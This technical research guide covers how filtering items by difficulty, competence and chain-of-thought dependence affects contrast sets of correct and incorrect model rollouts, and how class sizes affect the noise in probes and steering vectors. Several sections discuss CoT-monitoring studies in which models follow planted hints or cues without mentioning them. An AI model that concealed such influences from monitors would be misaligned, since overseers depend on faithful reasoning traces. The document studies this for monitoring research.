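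*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows mathematically that on hard prompts, the filter drops incorrect responses far more often than correct ones. A correct response nearly always has incorrect ones in its group, while an incorrect response is usually in a group that is entirely incorrect, which the filter discards. For an item with a pass rate of 0.02 and ten rollouts, the filter keeps practically every correct rollout but only about 17% of the incorrect ones. In DAPO, this strengthens the average penalty on the remaining incorrect responses but hardly changes the average reward for correct ones. In a contrast set, the remaining failures on hard items come only from items where the model also happened to succeed at least once.

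Unlike DAPO, a probe doesn't need mixed outcomes on each item. Rollouts from an item that the model always solves still affect the probe's weights and the average for the correct class. The reason to drop them is that they may teach the probe to recognise easy questions.

### Items that another model fails

A researcher can also select the items that a second model fails. This avoids regression to the mean in the first model's results, because chance variation in those results did not affect the selection. If the second model had the same pass rates as the first, it would also fail about 76 items in one run, with the same mix of easy and hard, but the first model's existing rollouts on those items would already show a pass rate of about 0.76. However, the selection depends on the second model's particular weaknesses.

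An early version of this idea is adversarial filtering, which removes examples that are easy for a model. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a form called AFLite that needs less compute, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely. AFLite uses a pretrained model to convert each example into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers, usually linear ones, on random parts of the data. It scores each example by how often classifiers that weren't trained on it predicted its label correctly, removes the highest-scoring examples, and repeats.

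The filter was meant to remove examples that a model can answer from superficial clues. On SNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on an equally small random sample lowered it only to 88.3%, so the loss of training data explains little of the drop. On one test where word overlap is misleading, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on filtered data and 88.4% after training on all of it, which is evidence that the filter removed real shortcuts.

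However, human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that AFLite may remove examples that are simply easy. A researcher therefore shouldn't apply it to correct and incorrect rollouts using the activations that the probe will read, because it would remove the rollouts that a linear probe can classify, whether the probe relies on a shortcut or on real evidence of an error.

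Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, then evaluated all 18 on the filtered sets. Stronger filtering models produced sets that were harder for nearly all the models. MNLI has the same three-answer task as SNLI but draws its sentences from more genres. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on it before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

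Filtering hurt a model's ranking most when that model was also used to build the filter. When the same pretrained model was used for both, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Rankings also varied with the choice of filtering model, partly because scores were clustered near chance. Phang and colleagues advised against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it. A researcher collecting rollouts for a probe should be similarly careful about using a closely related model as the second model, because the items may then reflect weaknesses both models acquired from the same training.

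Newer benchmarks filter questions by difficulty as they are written. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert questions. Candidate questions were tested on leading models before submission and rejected if the models answered them correctly. Human reviewers then checked the rest. This selection partly explains why those models scored low at release, but later models were not used in it.

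### Items that the model can solve

A competence filter helps researchers study why a model gives a wrong answer by excluding cases where it doesn't know the right one. Dhoot's 2026 replication, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, used such a filter in an experiment on planted hints. For each model, he kept 60 randomly chosen GPQA questions that the model had answered correctly, with a chain of thought, in at least two of four rollouts.

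The hints pointed to wrong options. A simple hint stated the option, while a complex one required a calculation, such as adding the positions of two letters in the alphabet and taking the remainder after dividing by four. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the competence filter roughly halved the rate at which the model chose the hinted option for complex hints and hardly changed it for simple ones.

Dhoot's explanation is that a model may land on the hinted option by accident when it can't solve the question. With four options, a model that ignores the hint and guesses evenly will choose the hinted one a quarter of the time. Models rarely followed complex hints, so accidental matches could make up much of the measured rate. Such matches would matter less for simple hints, which models followed more often. A researcher who labelled the unfiltered rollouts "followed the hint" and "didn't follow it" would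 therefore have put some ordinary wrong guesses in the first class.

Two correct answers out of four isn't strong evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses evenly and independently among four options gets at least two right 26% of the time. Requiring three correct answers lowers that to 5%, and requiring four lowers it to 0.4%, but stricter rules also remove questions whose answers the model knows less reliably. Because each model has its own set of questions, differences between models may come partly from the questions.

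*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) deals with that last problem by comparing eight models only on questions that all eight got right at first. It then measures retention, the share of these questions that a model still answers correctly when their presentation changes. The paper notes that its results apply only to this shared set, and that using the same questions doesn't make the models equally capable.

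Selecting items for a first success causes regression to the mean in the opposite direction. On the invented benchmark, the model answers 924 items correctly in one run. If the researcher reruns those items five times unchanged, the model will get only about 79% of them right in all five reruns. A retention rate of 79% after five rewordings therefore wouldn't be evidence that rewording matters, unless the researcher also measured retention on unchanged questions.

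A competence filter doesn't help much with a model that nearly always succeeds. On the invented benchmark, the two-out-of-four rule removes about 17 hard items, which makes the incorrect class slightly rarer. The filter is more useful when the model nearly always fails. *FUSE* (2026), which tests methods for picking the best of 50 responses, used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and excluded any with no correct response, because no method could succeed on those. On these questions, a randomly chosen response was right 52.1% of the time. That is close to an even balance, but the exclusion raised the figure, so it overstates how often the models succeed on the exam.

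### Faulty questions collect in hard subsets

Items with wrong answer keys look hard no matter how often the model solves them. Suppose the invented benchmark had ten extra items with wrong keys, about 1% of the total, and the researcher kept only items that the model failed in every rollout.

| Rollouts, all marked incorrect | Genuine items kept | Wrongly keyed items kept | Wrongly keyed share |
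|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 10 | 12% |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 86% |

Repeated failure removes bad luck, which is why a careful researcher might insist on it, but the wrong keys survive every additional rollout.

Audits of real benchmarks have found that many of the items models fail are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the description didn't mention. Three experts had already reviewed each problem when OpenAI built the benchmark. The audit gives no rate for the other 362 problems, so it doesn't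 show how much more common faults are among the hard ones.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) covers easier tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues ran several models on questions from 15 benchmarks that current models had nearly mastered, then read every question that at least one model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. In SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, the team removed 27 of 300 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to three more.

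Benchmarks that select questions because models fail them are especially prone to wrong answer keys, since a wrong key helps a question pass the difficulty check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, despite the benchmark's expert review. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is equally standard.

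Ambiguous questions are harder to filter out than questions with wrong answer keys. A wrongly keyed question has no correct rollouts, so mixed-outcome selection and competence filters will usually remove it. But if the model gives each of two defensible answers half the time, the question will almost certainly show both outcomes in ten rollouts and fall in the middle of any pass-rate band. Its "correct" and "incorrect" rollouts then differ in how the model read the question. Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in AFLite, where stronger filtering models left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. They couldn't tell whether those examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

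Memorisation can also cause a model to succeed on a faulty item in some rollouts and fail in others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the programming tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its chain of thought from the software's release notes. If a model remembers such a detail in only some rollouts, a probe trained on those rollouts could learn to detect recall instead of sound reasoning.

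Running several models helps to find questions that may be faulty. If strong models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the key, the researcher should check the key first. This method misses a wrong key when the models make the same mistake as the key, and a question that every model gets wrong isn't necessarily faulty. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 models it tested got wrong. Most asked for the best or most appropriate option, which can be a matter of opinion, but some required specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

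Automatically deleting every question that models miss would therefore also remove genuine model errors. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their benchmarks, most models still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", answering that "it" was the pen. A researcher has to read the question to tell that the answer key is right and the models are wrong.

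## Keeping only items that depend on chain of thought

A difficulty filter, which selects questions by how often the model gets them right, doesn't show whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. The model may already have an answer when it starts to write, and its chain of thought may only justify that answer. Researchers who study reasoning therefore often keep only items where the answer depends on the chain of thought. Depending on how they define dependence, this filter can remove some or all of the incorrect answers that a contrast set needs.

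### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested how much of the final answer is present before the chain of thought. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. At the last token before the chain of thought, they took the difference of means between rollouts that ended in "yes" and rollouts that ended in "no", and used it to predict the model's answers to new questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC was 0.999 on the anachronism questions and 0.878 on the logic questions.

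Adding the same vector during generation flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length. In one case, the steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token, including those of the final answer, so part of the effect may come from steering the answer directly.

Items like the anachronism questions are a problem for a researcher who wants a probe to detect faulty reasoning. The probe might instead learn how sure the model was at the start, which the researcher could have read from the prompt alone. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for filtering. It uses chains of thought to study how models handle safety-related decisions, and a chain that only justifies an existing answer could give a false picture of how the model reached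 that answer.

### Three definitions of dependence

Researchers use three main tests for CoT dependence:

- The direct answer is wrong and the CoT answer is right. This needs only two runs per item.
- Accuracy with CoT exceeds direct accuracy by some minimum amount. This needs repeated runs of each kind.
- The answer changes when the researcher removes or alters the reasoning, whether or not either answer is correct.

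METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a strict version of the accuracy test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It tested models on clues, which are short texts that encode an answer, such as an email containing a puzzle. Each model tried to solve 100 variations of a clue without a chain of thought (CoT). METR classed the clue as requiring CoT if the probability of the correct answer was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. It kept only clues that the model solved with CoT in at least 95% of 100 trials. CoT therefore raised accuracy by at least 94 percentage points on every remaining clue classed as requiring it.

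*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines a chain of thought (CoT) as necessary for a target answer if the model could not have given that answer without it. In practice, the model must produce the target answer less than 1% of the time without CoT, and the probability of reaching it by chance must also be low.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* instead inserts errors into the chain of thought and keeps only examples where this substantially lowers the model's performance. This method also favours correct answers, because performance can't fall on an item the model already gets wrong. A researcher who wants to include incorrect answers has to look for any change of answer, not just a loss of accuracy.

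### Sorting the 1,000 items

Suppose the researcher with the invented benchmark also collects one direct answer per item. Together with the CoT rollouts, these sort the items into four groups:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CoT answer right | 774 | 150 |
| CoT answer wrong | 16 | 60 |

Accuracy is still 92.4% with CoT, and direct accuracy is 79.0%. (The 76 failures also split into 60 on hard items and 16 on easy ones, but that is a separate division. An easy item can be wrong both ways.)

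The number of correct and incorrect CoT rollouts that remain depends on the rule:

| Items kept | CoT correct | CoT incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer wrong, CoT answer right | 150 | 0 |
| Direct answer wrong | 150 | 60 |
| The two answers differ, two options per question | 150 | 16 |
| The two answers differ, four options per question | 150 | about 56 |

If the researcher keeps only questions with a wrong direct answer and a right CoT answer, there are no incorrect CoT rollouts to contrast with the correct ones. The researcher could compare the 150 correct CoT rollouts with the 150 incorrect direct answers to the same questions, but then all of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones would contain written reasoning. The resulting vector would mostly represent the presence of a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*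 (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) cites earlier work that used a contrast between CoT and direct prompts to make a model reason step by step without asking it to.

Another option is to generate new CoT rollouts on the 150 items and label those. This is good practice anyway, because selection from a single run depends partly on luck. The model would fail about three times per run if all 150 items were easy, and about 42 times if as many as possible were hard. CoT has helped at least once on every one of these items, and over repeated runs the model would both succeed and fail on some of them.

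Keeping every item with a wrong direct answer is simpler and raises the incorrect share from 7.6% to 29%. However, the 60 incorrect rollouts may come from questions that are too hard for the model, while the 150 correct ones come from questions it can solve by reasoning. A probe could then separate the two groups by detecting which questions are too hard. On the invented benchmark, every pass rate is at least 0.70, so no item is too hard for the model, but a researcher with one rollout per item can't know that. They could check by rerunning the 60 items with CoT, since at least 42 should come out right.

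Both rules that require a wrong direct answer also discard the 16 items that the model gets right only without reasoning, about a fifth of its failures. These may be the most useful failures for studying bad reasoning. In an example from Mehrafarin and Konstas, LLaMA 3.1 8B had to pick a humorous edit of the band name "Counting Crows". Its direct answer, "counting brows", was correct. With a chain of thought, it decided that "mounting crows" was cleverer and chose that instead.

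Keeping items where the two answers differ retains these 16. How many of the 60 it retains depends on the answer format. With two options, two wrong answers are always the same, so all 60 drop out. With four options and unrelated errors, the two wrong answers would differ about two thirds of the time, so about 40 of the 60 would stay. A model probably tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so the actual number would be lower.

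### The four groups in real data

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested two models on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, with and without CoT. They report accuracy for each task and the number of questions that each model got wrong both ways, which was 1,867 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 1,441 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three groups follow approximately from these figures:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
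| Right both ways | 3,430 | 4,140 |
| Right only with CoT | 3,130 | 2,940 |
| Right only directly | 690 | 600 |
| Wrong both ways | 1,870 | 1,440 |

About a third of the questions are answered correctly only with CoT. Keeping every question with a wrong direct answer would leave about 3,130 correct and 1,870 incorrect CoT rollouts for LLaMA, which is plenty for a probe. But this filter would also discard more than a quarter of each model's CoT failures, because the direct answers to those questions were right.

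The same work suggests that some questions a model gets wrong both with and without chain of thought are still within its ability. Mehrafarin and Konstas replaced the last activation of the direct prompt with the activation from each token of a chain of thought in turn, and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. For each question, they averaged the activations that led to correct answers and subtracted half the average of those that led to wrong ones. They then turned the direct prompt's last activation to point in the resulting direction. This produced the right answer on 64% of the questions that LLaMA had got wrong both ways, and on 70% of those that Qwen had.

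They tried an average of about 185 activations per question for LLaMA and used the answer key to decide which ones worked. On a question with two options, some of these would probably give the right answer by luck. Luck explains less when answers are numerical. On the multistep arithmetic task, LLaMA scored 82% with the method, 66% with CoT and almost nothing when answering directly, so the method must have fixed some problems that the model had failed both with CoT and without it. To exclude questions beyond the model's ability, a researcher should test them with several more CoT rollouts instead of relying on two wrong answers.

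### What two accuracy figures reveal

Papers often report accuracy with and without CoT, but not how many items fall into each of the four groups. The two accuracies still limit how many items the model can get right only with CoT, so a researcher can estimate the size of a filtered set before running anything.

Write c for accuracy with CoT, d for direct accuracy, b for the share of items right only with CoT, and g for the share right only directly. Items that are right both ways count equally towards c and d, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

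c − d = b − g

Since g can't be negative, b is at least c − d. Every item in b is right with CoT and wrong directly, so b also can't exceed c or 1 − d. Together, these give

max(0, c − d) ≤ b ≤ min(c, 1 − d)

On the invented benchmark, b must lie between 13.4% and 21.0%, and the true value is 15.0%. Cox and colleagues tested each model on 500 questions per task, and their figures for Gemma 2 9B give these limits:

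| Task | Direct accuracy | CoT accuracy | Right only with CoT | Items out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 24.2% to 34.6% | 121 to 173 |
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.4% to 12.6% | 2 to 63 |

The logic task will supply at least 121 items. On anachronisms, an accuracy gain of 0.4 points could mean that chain of thought changed almost no answers, or that it corrected 63 and made 61 correct ones wrong.

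The number of incorrect CoT rollouts is even less certain. If the researcher keeps every logic question with a wrong direct answer, the set has 173 items, of which 0 to 52 are wrong with CoT. For anachronisms, the set has 63 items, of which up to 61 could be wrong with CoT. To find the actual numbers, the researcher has to compare the direct and CoT answers for each item.

The true share will often be closer to the lower limit, because questions that are hard without CoT tend to be hard with it too. For LLaMA in Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, the limits are 27% and 55%, and the share is about 34%. If success with CoT were independent of success without it, the share would be c(1 − d), or 39%.

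*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) reports comparable shares for systems that use CoT only when the model's confidence in its direct answer is low. CoT corrected a wrong direct answer on 24.7% of queries for Qwen3-8B, 18.8% for Qwen3-32B and 29.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures exclude queries that CoT would have corrected but where the system didn't use it. The direct and CoT answers were both wrong on about 12% to 16% of queries, so keeping only queries with wrong direct answers would leave a fairly large incorrect class for these models.

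### Lucky guesses and missing direct answers

A correct direct answer doesn't prove that the model doesn't need CoT, especially when a question has few options. On Web of Lies, a task that asks whether the last person in a chain of claims is telling the truth, LLaMA scored 51% directly and 92% with CoT. Guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%. If LLaMA was guessing, nearly all of its 230 correct CoT answers depended on the reasoning, but a filter that requires a wrong direct answer would keep only 100 to 122 of them. It would drop the rest only because LLaMA happened to guess right.

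Sampling the direct answer several times and measuring how much CoT raises accuracy reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but the minimum gain has to suit the number of options. A model that guesses without CoT is right half the time on a two-option question, so CoT can raise its accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. On a four-option question, it guesses right 25% of the time, so its accuracy with CoT must exceed 75% for a gain of more than 50 points. METR avoided most lucky guesses by replacing multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers.

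The choice of direct-answer prompt also affects the size of the set. In an August 2025 note, METR kept the 152 of 546 GPQA questions on which a model did more than 50% better with CoT than with one direct-answer prompt. An earlier study, which used a different model and the best of 20 direct-answer prompts, kept 59. A poor direct-answer prompt makes items look more dependent on CoT than they are, so it is sensible to try several, but choosing the best prompt separately for each item can hide real dependence. If a model guesses at random among four options once for each of 20 prompts, at least one guess will be right 99.7% of the time. The researcher should instead choose the prompt with the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions and use it for every item.

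Some models may fail to give any direct answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 classified short texts as positive or negative with 79% accuracy when it used chain of thought and 3% when it didn't. The paper concludes that the model can't function without step-by-step reasoning. Three other forms of the direct prompt all gave 0%, which the paper takes as evidence that the output format wasn't the cause.

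Lack of ability probably doesn't explain such a low score, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time. To score 0%, it would have to choose the wrong label every time or give no usable label. The latter seems more likely, perhaps because the model starts to reason anyway and runs out of tokens. Rewording the prompt wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Counting these responses as wrong would make nearly every item that the model solves with CoT look dependent on it.

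Dhoot tested the effect of this choice by calculating dependence twice, once from answered rollouts only and once with truncated and missing answers counted as wrong. The results mostly agreed, but OLMo-3-32B and gpt-oss-120b looked more dependent on CoT by the second method because they often gave no direct answer. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on one difficult type of problem, dependence became negative because its chain of thought often hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Missing direct answers therefore need their own label, like other unusable output, and researchers should check that a model can answer very easy questions directly before interpreting its failures on harder ones.

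### Removing the reasoning and altering it select different items

Cox and colleagues also compared two ways of interfering with a chain of thought. For each model and task, they took 50 rollouts with correct answers. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the final answer. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B changed its answer:

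| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning altered |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2% | 70% |
| Logic | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 52% | 54% |

On anachronisms, 35 of the 50 rollouts would count as CoT-dependent if the researcher altered the reasoning, but only one would if the researcher removed it. Cox and colleagues explain that removing the reasoning tests whether the model needs it to reach the answer, while altering it tests whether contrary reasoning can override an answer the model already has. For example, a model can answer correctly without any reasoning that a soldier at Iwo Jima couldn't have had an iPhone, and still give the opposite answer after a text that argues for it. Removal is therefore the better test for a researcher who wants items where the model's own reasoning produced the answer.

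Removing the reasoning still differs from asking for a direct answer. The prompt in the ellipsis test included worked examples with full reasoning, whereas the examples in the direct-answer prompt had none. Cox and colleagues expected this difference to make the ellipsis test easier.

The sports questions, which ask whether a statement about sport is plausible, don't fit that expectation. Gemma 2 9B scored 77.8% directly and 89.0% with CoT, so at most 22.2% of all items, or a quarter of those it got right with CoT, can be right only with CoT. But removing the reasoning changed the answer in 52% of the sampled rollouts. Even with 50 rollouts, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The unusual prompt, which has an ellipsis where the examples have reasoning, may have caused the extra changes. Researchers should therefore compare a sample of the removed-reasoning results with ordinary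 direct answers.

Because Cox and colleagues tested only correct rollouts, their rates don't measure how often an incorrect answer depends on its reasoning. A researcher building a correct/incorrect contrast set would have to run the same test on both classes. If only the correct rollouts had to pass it, the two classes would differ in dependence on chain of thought as well as in correctness.

### Dependence varies by model

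One model may need CoT to answer a question that another can answer directly. Dhoot measured this with the kind of encoded hints described earlier, subtracting each model's accuracy at decoding a hint when it had to answer immediately from its accuracy with CoT. Almost all the models could solve short elimination puzzles immediately, but OLMo-3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed CoT. Most models needed CoT to multiply multi-digit numbers, though Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't.

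With CoT, nearly every model decoded every kind of hint, so almost all the variation came from what the models could do without it. Within each type of problem, making the hint more complicated had little effect on accuracy without CoT. A model that could add two letter positions without CoT could usually handle the version with a multiplication too, and a model that couldn't multiply four-digit numbers did no better with three-digit ones. A person's judgment of difficulty is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether an item depends on CoT. These were short decoding problems, so the pattern may differ on ordinary benchmark questions.

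The benchmark questions in Cox and colleagues' experiments show similar differences between models. On the logic task, CoT raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24.2 points but left Gemma 2 2B's almost unchanged. On anachronisms, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered the 1.5B version's by 10.4 points.

A published list of CoT-dependent items may therefore not apply to a different model. Filtering separately for each model makes probes hard to compare across models, as with competence filters, unless the researcher keeps only the items that depend on CoT for every model.

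### Keeping rollouts that ignored the cue

A similar choice arises with planted cues. Nguyen and colleagues kept rollouts that ignored the cue, which preserved their small classes but made the effect of steering harder to interpret.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a cue as used if the model chose the option it pointed to, and called the use hidden if the chain of thought didn't mention the cue. On GPQA, with a cue citing a Stanford professor, steering Gemma-3 12B raised the share of rollouts that mentioned the cue from 0.55 to 0.62. Faithfulness improved less than this increase suggests, since the share of cue-using rollouts that hid the cue fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. They conclude that most of the gain came from rollouts that hadn't used the cue.

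Their figures also allow an estimate of how often the cue was mentioned in each group:

| Benchmark | Chose the cued option: before → after steering | Chose another option: before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 61% → 63% | about 43% → 60% |
| MMLU | 69% → 95% | about 59% → 86% |

On GPQA, steering mainly made the model mention a cue that it hadn't followed. These mentions may be accurate, since a model might consider a cue and reject it, but they don't reveal a hidden influence on the answer. On MMLU, steering raised mentions both when the model had followed the cue and when it hadn't, and hidden use fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Combining the two groups therefore exaggerated the benefit on GPQA but not on MMLU, a difference that is visible only when the rates are reported separately.

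Filtering on cue use would have removed a lot of data. Average cue use on GPQA ranged from 41% to 71% across the three models, so filtering would have cut a typical training set of about 277 rollouts to between 114 and 197, before any division into classes. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B followed the professor's suggestion in only 32% of rollouts.

The filter would also keep some accidental matches, like those that Dhoot's competence filter was meant to reduce. The Gemma models were wrong on about 85% of the cued GPQA questions and chose the cued option on about 68%. On the other 17%, they chose one of the two remaining wrong options, an average of about 8.5% for each. If ordinary mistakes fell equally on all three wrong options, about one in eight of the rollouts that seemed to follow the cue would be ordinary mistakes.

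METR had the same problem with its clues, many of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored more than 85% of the time. Keeping only the rollouts in which the model used a clue would have removed nearly all the data. METR also feared that this would bias the results, because a model may be more likely to use a clue that it can solve without reasoning, or may use clues mostly when it is also concealing something. METR instead wrote an unusual prompt that made models use the clues, and analysed only the clues that the Claude models then used at least 95% of the time. This preserved the data, but METR acknowledges that the prompt may also make models mention the clues more often than they normally would.

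Nguyen and colleagues' other results suggest that the filter matters more for measuring a steering vector's effect than for building the vector. A vector they built from template text, with no real rollouts, worked about as well as the one from labelled rollouts. None of their vectors came only from rollouts that followed the cue, so they didn't test the filter directly. When data are scarce, a researcher can build the vector from all the rollouts, record whether each one followed the cue, and report the steering effect separately for the two groups.

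## How unequal and small classes affect a probe or steering vector

Filtering usually leaves two classes of different sizes, and the smaller one may contain only a few dozen rollouts. Two of the training sets that Nguyen and colleagues built from GPQA illustrate the effect. For Gemma-3 12B, with the cue that cites a Stanford professor, 171 chains of thought mentioned the cue and 112 didn't. For Qwen-3.5 9B, with a cue in a block of XML metadata, 41 mentioned it and 242 didn't. Both sets contain 283 rollouts, but by the formula below, a difference of means computed from the second set has about twice the variance.

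### The smaller class limits the precision

With unlimited rollouts, the difference of means would equal δ, the true difference between the average activations of the two classes. With n₁ rollouts in one class and n₀ in the other, the researcher gets an estimate v that misses δ by some random amount. Averaging n₁ independent activations divides the variance of each entry by n₁, and subtracting one average from the other adds their variances. Over all the entries, the expected squared distance between v and δ is therefore

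tr(Σ) (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, assumed to be the same for both classes. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the activation vector's entries, and measures how widely the activations from one class's rollouts scatter around their average.

Each class average has the right expected value however many rollouts go into it, so v does too, and an unequal ratio doesn't bias it towards the larger class. The ratio affects only the precision of v, which depends mostly on the smaller class because that class's fraction makes up most of the sum.

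Two equal classes of m rollouts would have an expected squared error of tr(Σ) × 2/m. Setting this equal to the formula gives the equivalent size of an unequal set:

m = 2n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

| Class sizes | Total | Equivalent size per class | Limit if only the larger class grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 and 112 (Gemma-3 12B) | 283 | 135 | 224 |
| 41 and 242 (Qwen-3.5 9B) | 283 | 70 | 82 |
| 924 and 76 (invented benchmark) | 1,000 | 140 | 152 |
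| 140 and 60 (its hard items only) | 200 | 84 | 120 |

However large the larger class gets, the equivalent size stays below twice the size of the smaller class. For Qwen, adding ten thousand rollouts that don't mention the cue would raise the equivalent size from 70 to just under 82. Adding 41 that do mention it would instead raise it to about 122. In the last two rows, dropping the easy items removes much of the difference in difficulty between the classes, but it also cuts the equivalent size from 140 to 84.

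Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a setting where the larger class is very easy to enlarge. A researcher compares examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, with N random examples from the training data. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the resulting vector falls in proportion to 1/N, for both logistic regression and the difference of means. Their experiments on images, tables and text, with N between 10 and 300, gave roughly the same result. They recommend the difference of means and as many random examples as possible for anyone who needs a stable direction.

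However, Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed, so their variance covers only the choice of random examples. A researcher who studies errors has to treat the errors as a sample too, because another run would produce different ones. If the smaller class has 50 examples and the larger class grows from 50 to 500, the larger class's contribution to the variance falls by 90%, but the total variance falls by only 45%.

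Because of its two assumptions, the formula probably underestimates the noise when errors are rare. There may be more ways to get a question wrong than to get it right, in which case incorrect rollouts scatter more widely than correct ones. If they scattered twice as widely, the noise on the invented benchmark would nearly double.

Repeated rollouts on the same question also aren't independent. If each question has k rollouts, and a share ρ of the variance comes from differences between questions, the effective number of rollouts is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Rerunning the 76 failed items ten times gave about 180 incorrect rollouts on 60 hard questions, or three per question. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 90, and even unlimited reruns of the same 60 questions couldn't raise it above 120.

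### How far the direction can be off

Researchers often rescale a steering vector, so its direction matters more than its length. A convenient measure is the cosine between v and δ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + R (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)), where R = tr(Σ) / ‖δ‖²

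R compares the scatter within a class with the squared distance between the class averages. (The approximation is worse if most of the scatter lies along a few directions, because the noise then does too.)

If R is 50, the set of 171 and 112 rollouts would give a vector with a cosine of 0.76 with the true direction, and the set of 41 and 242 would give 0.64. Adding more rollouts to the larger class, however many, would raise the 0.64 to no more than 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues used three steering strengths, the middle one being 5. At that strength, a vector with a cosine of 0.64 moves the activation by 3.2 along the true direction and by 3.8 in directions that are only noise.

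A researcher doesn't know R in advance, but can estimate the cosine by splitting the data in half. The steps are to divide the questions at random into two halves, build a vector from each, and calculate the cosine s between the two vectors. All the rollouts on a question have to stay in the same half. Each half has twice the noise of the full set, and both vectors are noisy, so s understates the quality of the full vector. The correction is

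cosine of the full vector with δ ≈ √(2s / (1 + s))

For example, a cosine of 0.40 between the vectors from two halves of the data implies that the full vector has a cosine of about 0.76 with the vector that unlimited data would give. Averaging over many random splits gives a steadier estimate. This method measures only sampling noise. If the correct rollouts come from easier questions, that difference is present in both halves, so comparing them won't reveal it.

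### Experiments with different numbers of examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly a difference-of-means vector converges as more examples are used. He used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each example was a pair of prompts with the same question, one followed by an answer that matched the behaviour and the other by an answer that didn't. For each dataset, he built a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 trials at each size, and calculated the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference.

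Most datasets passed an agreement of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. This fits the formula fairly well, since a dataset at exactly 0.90 with 100 pairs should reach about 0.94 with 150. The agreement is too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and partly share its noise. The effect is modest at these sizes, since by the same approximation an agreement of 0.90 with 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction.

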